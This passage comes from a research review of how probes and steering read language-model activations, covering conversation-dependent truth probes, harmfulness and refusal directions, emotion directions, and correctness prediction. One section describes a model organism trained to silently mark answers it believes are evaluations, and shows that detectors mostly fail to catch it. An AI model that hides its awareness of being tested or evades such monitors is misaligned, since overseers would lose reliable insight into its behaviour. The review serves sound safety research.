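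In the experiment, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting valid next words. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the model learns the structure before using it. Old meanings remained, however. When they put the days of the week in a new circular order, the first two principal components still showed the normal order, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth.

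*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives a simpler explanation. Some attention heads copy information from the previous token. Others, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy what followed them. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the model can predict "bird" at the next "apple" without representing a grid.

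Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid. Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, left accuracy at about 0.85.

The grid may therefore be a by-product of copying and averaging. Each occurrence of "apple" contains some information from the neighbour before it, so an average over many occurrences blends information from all its neighbours. The study reproduced a grid by taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. But the previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so this simple explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens.

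Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters can use the structure later in the prompt. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was the start of their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although the activations reflected the grid equally well. An induction mechanism would explain this, because it looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text. This works when the current token is a word from the walk, but when the walk is in the user's message, closing template tokens come after its last word.

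In a harder test, Lepori and colleagues followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as "move two places down the grid", and asked the models to apply it to a new case. Accuracy reached only about 40% even on the small grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule. The activations of the same words reflected the grid less well in the rule examples than in the walk. An analyst who found the grid in the walk's activations could easily have overestimated how well the models could use it.

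### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a probe keeps its meaning as a conversation continues. They added a yes-or-no question to the conversation, followed by either "Yes" or "No" as the assistant's answer, and recorded the activation on that supplied answer. A logistic regression learned to separate true answers from false ones. The researchers summarised its performance with a margin:

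```
margin = sum over questions of [ score(true answer) − score(false answer) ]
```

A negative margin means the probe generally scores false answers as more factual than true ones. In Gemma 3 27B, the margin was clearly positive with no conversation before the question, but it became negative after the user declared an "opposite day" and the prompt showed two reversed answers.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe detected the expected answer instead of the true one, so they trained a second probe on data that included opposite-day prompts with their true labels. They tested it on two prewritten conversations, in which the model appears to claim consciousness or describe the spiritual power of chakras. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. This reversal appeared at all depths from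 about a third of the way up the model, where the probe first became reliable.

Conversations the model had not written produced a change similar to that from a real exchange about consciousness with the same model. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Explicitly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representation follows the role the model is playing at the time, and that the model's underlying knowledge may not have changed.

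The model's own answers changed in the same way as the probe's scores:

| Accuracy of Gemma 3 27B's answers | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Questions about consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Questions about chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

In these two conversations, the probe kept its direction where the model still answered correctly and reversed where the model mostly answered incorrectly. The probe may therefore detect which answer fits the conversation. Training on opposite-day prompts was meant to rule this out, but it covered only one way of separating truth from the expected answer. The study used few conversations, and asking the question may have shifted the role.

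### What this means for a probe trained on short prompts

A longer context can make a probe less accurate in two ways that need different fixes. Suppose the probe classifies an answer as true when its score is above zero.

| Situation | Score of true answer | Score of false answer | Result | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | +2 | −2 | both correct | 1 |
| Context raises all scores by 3 | +5 | +1 | false answer passes | 1 |
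| Context reverses the order | −1 | +2 | both wrong | 0 |

A new threshold fixes the second case but not the third. Reversing the probe's sign would fix the third but break the probe on general questions, because their scores keep their order. Both situations can occur in the same conversation, so no single correction works for all questions.

Before using such a probe on long conversations, an analyst should test it after different numbers of turns, using statements about the conversation's topic that are known to be true or false. General test questions would make the probe look more reliable than it is, because their scores barely change over a conversation. Adding some unusual contexts to the training data is worthwhile but does not guarantee that the probe will work, as the failure of the probe trained on opposite-day prompts shows. The tests should also vary role tags and text styles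 independently, because either can change a score.

Because of the causal mask, the drift affects only new tokens. If a user makes a claim in the first turn and repeats it in the tenth, its two scores may differ, so a monitor should store the position of each score as well as its value.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Lampinen and colleagues also found that the same steering intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Tests on a small model may miss these problems, because the change in the probe's scores was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version.

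## What the last prompt tokens show about the coming reply

An activation at the end of a prompt may reflect the request, the coming reply, or both. To separate the two, researchers use prompts where the request and the reply differ in the property being studied.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models normally refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two groups could be detecting either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often when the template tokens after the request are missing. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the last instruction token with the last prompt token in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

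The test depends on the model's mistakes, which are harmful requests it accepts and harmless ones it refuses. At each layer and position, Zhao and colleagues computed the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for accepted harmless ones. They then scored each mistake by its similarity to the two:

```
s(h) = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)
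```

| Typical sign of s | Last instruction token | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model accepts | positive | negative |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | negative | positive |

Activations at the last instruction token group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last prompt token group by whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other closing template tokens and the two tokens before the last instruction token. The last instruction token was the only position where both harmless requests the model refused and harmful requests it complied with grouped by harmfulness in every model tested.

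Neither column is conclusive. Harmful requests probably share vocabulary whether or not the model accepts them, which could explain part of the first column. Zhao and colleagues raise another explanation for the second column, that the model may accept a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless. In that case, the last prompt token would still reflect harmfulness as the model computes it.

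Zhao and colleagues used steering to distinguish these explanations. The difference between the harmful and harmless centres at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction, and a similar difference at the last prompt token gives a refusal direction. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction to the activations on a harmless request makes the models refuse, so to separate their effects, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No".

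| Request | Direction added | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Harmfulness | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal | No | No |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness, reversed | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | Certainly | No |

The last row is the most informative because the model denied that a bomb could cause harm. If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer would have stayed "Certainly", so the direction seems to favour negative words whatever the question is. The second row is therefore weaker evidence, because the model would have answered "No" about the cake even if the refusal direction had also changed its assessment of harm. The experiment is good evidence for two separate directions, but the "refusal" direction may represent little more than the words that begin a refusal, as would be natural at the position where the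 model predicts its first word.

Later studies found similar structure in other models. *HARC* (2026) reports it in five model families and constructs corresponding directions at the reply's tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions differ most in late layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the result to the reasoning model GPT-OSS, where the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.16. The average harmfulness scores of harmful and harmless prompts were about five standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC above 0.999 if the scores were normally distributed. Among the four models the study compared, refusal followed harmfulness in two and broader moral content in a third, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

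### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotion is another property that can differ between a message and its reply, since a frightened user may need a calm answer. Anthropic researchers studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made a direction for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate":

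1. The model wrote short stories in which a character experiences the emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics.
2. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story's tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the emotion's 1,200 stories.
3. They subtracted the average over all emotions.
4. They removed the main directions along which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, enough to cover half of that variation.

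```
v(e) = average activation for emotion e − average over all emotions
v(e) ← v(e) − sum over k of  ( u_k · v(e) ) u_k
```

Each u_k is one of the main directions from neutral text, scaled to length 1. A token's reading for an emotion measures how far its activation points along v(e). Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The stories are in the third person, so the researchers checked whether the directions also work in chats. They wrote twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from an unemployed person who has just received an eviction notice. The readings at the colon after "Assistant", the last prompt token, generally matched the intended emotion. The reading for "loving" rose in all twelve, which suggests that activations at the colon reflect the tone of the coming reply as well as the user's mood.

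The directions also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between 64 activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. An activity's rating had a correlation of 0.71 with the "blissful" reading on the activity's tokens and −0.74 with the "hostile" reading. Adding the "blissful" direction to the tokens of half the activities raised their ratings by an average of 212 points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to about 77%. Adding "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303 points, enough to reduce a 50% win rate to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with an emotion closely tracked that emotion's original correlation with the ratings (r = 0.85).

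This is good evidence that the model uses these directions on prompt tokens. But each added vector was half as long as a typical activation, and the researchers added it at several layers, so natural differences in the readings may have much smaller effects. They stress that the results do not imply that the model has subjective experiences.

### The user's full stop and the colon after "Assistant"

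To tell the user's emotion apart from the reply's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages for which the two should differ. In one, the user is sure that several weeks of chest pains are nothing to worry about. In another, the user has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Every message ends with "What do you think?"

The researchers compared emotion readings at the full stop near the end of the message with those at the colon after "Assistant" and found a correlation of only 0.11. They then had the model generate the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over them. This average had a correlation of 0.87 with the colon's readings and 0.59 with the full stop's. Squaring these correlations shows that the colon's readings account for about 76% of the variation in the reply's average, and the full stop's for about 35%.

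These correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight prompts. Each prompt gives readings for many emotions, so a plot can have many points but little independent evidence.

Pooling emotions can also inflate a correlation. If "loving" read 5 and "angry" read 1 at both the colon and the reply for every prompt, the correlation over all the points would be 1, even though the colon would contain no information about how one reply differs from another. The "loving" reading rose at the colon for all eight prompts, so pooling may explain part of the 0.87. Subtracting each emotion's average over the prompts before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

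The colon also comes immediately before the first generated token, while the full stop comes before the user has asked for an opinion. A fairer test would compare several positions between the two and use a later part of the reply. The low correlation between the full stop and the colon is more striking, because they are only a few tokens apart. But the researchers chose prompts that should produce a mismatch, so ordinary conversations will probably show a higher correlation.

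### A safe and a dangerous dose

Sofroniew and colleagues also traced the readings across layers and positions for a Tylenol message like the one in the Jacobian lens study, with a dose of either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The two versions differ only in the first digit of the dose, so any difference in the activations must start at that digit.

At the digit, the reading for "terrified" does not clearly differ between doses in early layers. In late layers, it rises for the dangerous dose as the model combines the number with the surrounding text. The difference is largest at the colon after "Assistant", just before the model responds with either concern or reassurance.

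A second pair of prompts helps explain how early and late layers differ. The user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In early layers, the "happy" reading differs between the prompts mostly at "hard" and "good", and hardly at all over the shared description. In late layers, the difference persists through the shared text and is pronounced at the colon. Early layers therefore seem to represent the emotional tone of the current word, while late layers add context. This also explains the result for the digits, since neither 1 nor 8 has much emotional tone of its own.

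The Tylenol user expresses relief, so a high "terrified" reading on the user's tokens can't represent the user's stated emotion. Readings on user tokens often follow the user's feelings, but they can also reflect how dangerous the situation is. But this pair of prompts alone can't rule out that the reading rises with larger numbers in general. A useful control would be a prompt in which the larger number is reassuring.

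None of these readings shows a lasting mood. The researchers trained a separate classifier to recognise a speaker's emotion even when it was irrelevant to the current words. Its accuracy was 39% to 83% on five kinds of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But on natural documents, the passages it scored highest had little recognisable emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data. If the model tracks a speaker's emotion over time, it may do so by retrieving that emotion from earlier tokens when needed.

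### Predicting correctness from the question

A model's tone can be settled before it writes the first word, but whether its answer is correct may depend on many later steps. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested how well correctness can be predicted from the question alone. They trained linear probes on activations recorded after the question and before the first generated token, in three model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A direction learned from trivia questions also predicted success on other knowledge datasets. It was a better predictor than the model's stated confidence and baselines without access to activations.

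Such a probe may simply detect hard questions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared activations with human difficulty, measured directly from student results on about 4,000 competition mathematics problems. Linear probes on the template tokens at the end of the prompt predicted the human difficulty score with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40 to 0.64. However, at every reasoning setting, the probe for GPT-OSS-20B's success predicted the model's failures better than the true human difficulty score did.

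The probe therefore detects more than how hard a question is for people. The additional signal may not be specific to one model, because some questions may be hard for language models in general but easy for students. A stricter baseline would use other models' success rates on the same questions. If the probe still added information beyond that baseline, it would be detecting the strengths and weaknesses of the model under study.

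Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. The next table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics, where the model answers each question five times and is scored on its majority answer.

| Reasoning effort | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Small neural network, AUROC | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
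| Word frequencies (TF-IDF), AUROC | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Question length, AUROC | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still present at high effort but harder to extract linearly, since the neural network recovers most of the lost performance. The evidence for this is weak, because the network did worse than the linear probe at medium effort. When predicting the success rate itself at high effort, the network reached a rank correlation of only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. Because 92% of answers were correct, there were few failures to train or test on, so some of the variation is probably noise. Wording explained more of the result on coding problems, where the TF-IDF baseline reached an AUROC of up to 0.86, close to the best probe's 0.91.

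### Hallucination probes before and after generation

Probes for hallucination, meaning confident but false statements, allow a more direct comparison of readings before and after generation. Most earlier probes learned from one answer per question, labelled right or wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, argue that this label is misleading before generation, when the model could still give either kind of answer. They sampled ten answers per question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong:

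```
y    = wrong answers / 10
loss = − y log(risk) − (1 − y) log(1 − risk)
```

If the model's most probable answer is correct but six of ten samples are wrong, the conventional error label is 0 and the soft target is 0.6. The risk in the formula is the output of a logistic probe with attention pooling over the prompt tokens.

Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested five models of up to nine billion parameters on three question-answering datasets, with AUROC averaged over the models.

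| Reading | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question length | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Before generation, linear probe | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Before generation, attention probe with soft targets | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| After generation, linear probe | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| After generation, attention probe with soft targets | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The new probe did about as well before generation as a conventional linear probe did after it. Most of the improvement came from attention pooling, which raised the average on SQuAD from 0.63 to 0.75. Soft targets added another 0.03. When the new probe was used at both stages, waiting for the answer helped most on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. It also helped on SQuAD but made almost no difference on Natural Questions.

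The HotpotQA column should be read with some caution. For several models, the percentage scores with conventional labels and soft targets match to two decimal places, which is unlikely for probes trained on different targets. The study also has no baseline based on the question's words or estimated difficulty, so the probe may be detecting topics on which these models often fail.

### Averaging over prompt and generated tokens

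Generation can also change how accessible a prompt's meaning is. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. They then tested whether captions of similar-looking images had similar activations by comparing two tables, one with the similarity of every pair of captions in the language model and one with the similarity of every pair of images in a vision model. The alignment score is higher when the tables agree more closely.

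Averaging the activations of 128 generated tokens gave an alignment score of 0.410, higher than that of any one of those tokens. Averaging over prompt tokens gave a score of 0.184, about the same as that of a single token near the end of the prompt.

The causal mask explains part of the difference, because early caption tokens dilute the average: they can't attend to the rest of the caption, as every generated token can. Wang and colleagues also found that different parts of the reply contributed complementary information. The reply typically began with a generic preamble and repeated the prompt, then recalled relevant facts and described the scene.

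This last stage suggests that the gap also arises because a description can include visual details that the caption leaves out. The generated tokens then contain more text about the image, as well as better representations of the caption. The comparison also uses the final layer by default, where activations mainly reflect the next token. That token is often a visual detail during a description, whereas at a prompt token the activations reflect only a guess at the caption's next word. A middle layer would allow a fairer comparison.

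When the user's text already states a property clearly, a probe for that property can become less accurate further into the reply, as sentiment and spam probes did in Khatri's experiment.

### Evaluation awareness without spoken signs

Later tokens do not always help researchers detect something the model leaves unsaid. Some models write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. If they stop, they may no longer recognise tests, or they may recognise them without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B that provides a label for each prompt in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A "model organism" is a model deliberately trained to have a property researchers want to study.

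They first trained it on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from the trained model's reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers. On HarmBench, a safety test, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the system prompt stated that this was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset in the steering tests.

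The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations at 11 positions in the prompt, reasoning and answer. They built their detection methods on the original model, in which the symbol had no such meaning. All three types of method worked best at the assistant header, just before the reasoning began. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each type at that position.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
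|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these medians are probably too favourable, because they describe the best of ten probes and 22 lens readouts and include BBH, where Donnelly and colleagues found that the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians would be 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle. On WildChat and Triggers, the probes' scores fell to near chance further into the reasoning.

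The symbol usually stayed the same when the model answered a prompt again, so the prompt largely determines whether it appears. The detectors therefore did poorly because they failed to extract the relevant information, not because of random sampling. Part of the problem may be a mismatch between the detectors' training and the label. The symbol appeared mostly on exam-style questions. Its rank correlation was 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a prompt looked like a test question, but slightly negative with remarks about an evaluator's intentions. A detector of suspected safety tests could therefore work correctly and still score badly here. As in the study by Heidari and colleagues, a result on one benchmark is weak evidence about performance on another.

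### What a prompt reading cannot contain

When a model samples its reply, the same prompt can lead to a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. The prompt's activations are the same both times, so at best they can show how likely a correct answer is.

Random sampling of answers limits even a perfect probe. Suppose that half the questions have a 20% chance of a wrong answer and the other half an 80% chance. A probe that recovers these probabilities exactly gives every question in the same group the same score. If we draw a random wrong answer and a random correct one, the wrong one comes from a harder question 64% of the time, and both come from the same group 32% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. An AUROC of 0.80 on sampled answers could therefore be the best that any method can achieve from the prompt alone.

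Comparing several answers to the same question shows what generated tokens add. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for every token. On logic puzzles, a probe that also used the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Kirin excluded answers that stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens. On 1,164 further questions, simple features of the question and token probabilities together predicted success about as well as the probe did. Much of the probe's signal could therefore have come from question difficulty.

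In 73 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. Question difficulty cannot explain this result, because it is the same for both answers. A probe reading only the prompt's activations would score both answers the same and do no better than 50%, so the advantage must come from the generated tokens. Their activations do not necessarily add anything beyond the text, because a language model that read only the text did about as well. The same test on school mathematics problems was inconclusive.

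If the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the whole reply, apart from small differences caused by numerical rounding. But the model may need hundreds of further steps to work out the result, and a weighted sum of prompt activations cannot perform those steps. This is consistent with the weaker predictions for GPT-OSS at high reasoning effort and for HotpotQA.

### Forecasts and decisions already made

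A probe can predict a reply whether or not the model has already chosen it. Sion points out that "pre-output" only means that the activations were recorded before the first output token, and the model may have settled on its answer by then. His framework separates three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that activations contain information about possible futures, that the model computed this information by working through those futures, and that the information influences the model's choice.

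A probe can predict failure from a question's difficulty even when the activations don't encode a decision about the reply. The refusal direction is closer to a decision, since adding it to the activations changes the reply. An analyst can compare a refusal probe with the model's probabilities for the first reply token. If those probabilities predict refusal just as well, the probe may only be detecting which word is likely to come first.

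During generation, what looks like a forecast can be a check of an answer the model has already written. Kirin found that 56% of the usable answers to 510 logic questions gave the correct conclusion before the final-answer line. His earlier test used everything up to that line and could not distinguish a forecast from a check, so he added the test on the first 48 tokens.

Sion used the framework to test whether a model's activations also represent the route the model does not choose. The prompt gave Gemma 4 31B the rules of a small maze-like graph, and the model had to answer with A or B, whichever was the first step of the better route. The scores for "A" and "B" at the last prompt token already give the model's choice, so Sion looked for the other route in the activation at that token.

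His first target was the end of the rejected route. In all 300 pilot cases, it had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it by comparing numbers. A probe that predicted it might therefore be using information from the prompt rather than a representation of the future. He changed the target to the second state on the rejected route. The probe had to pick this state from six candidates in both of two related graphs, and it did so for 2.0% of 293 pairs. Random guessing would succeed for 2.8%, and a baseline using simple text features and the model's choice succeeded for 19.5%.

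In an exploratory follow-up, Sion changed the rejected route while keeping the model's choice and the vectors for the candidate states the same. Accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. The original probe could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so it might have missed any representation of the rejected route. These results therefore do not show that the model ignores that route.
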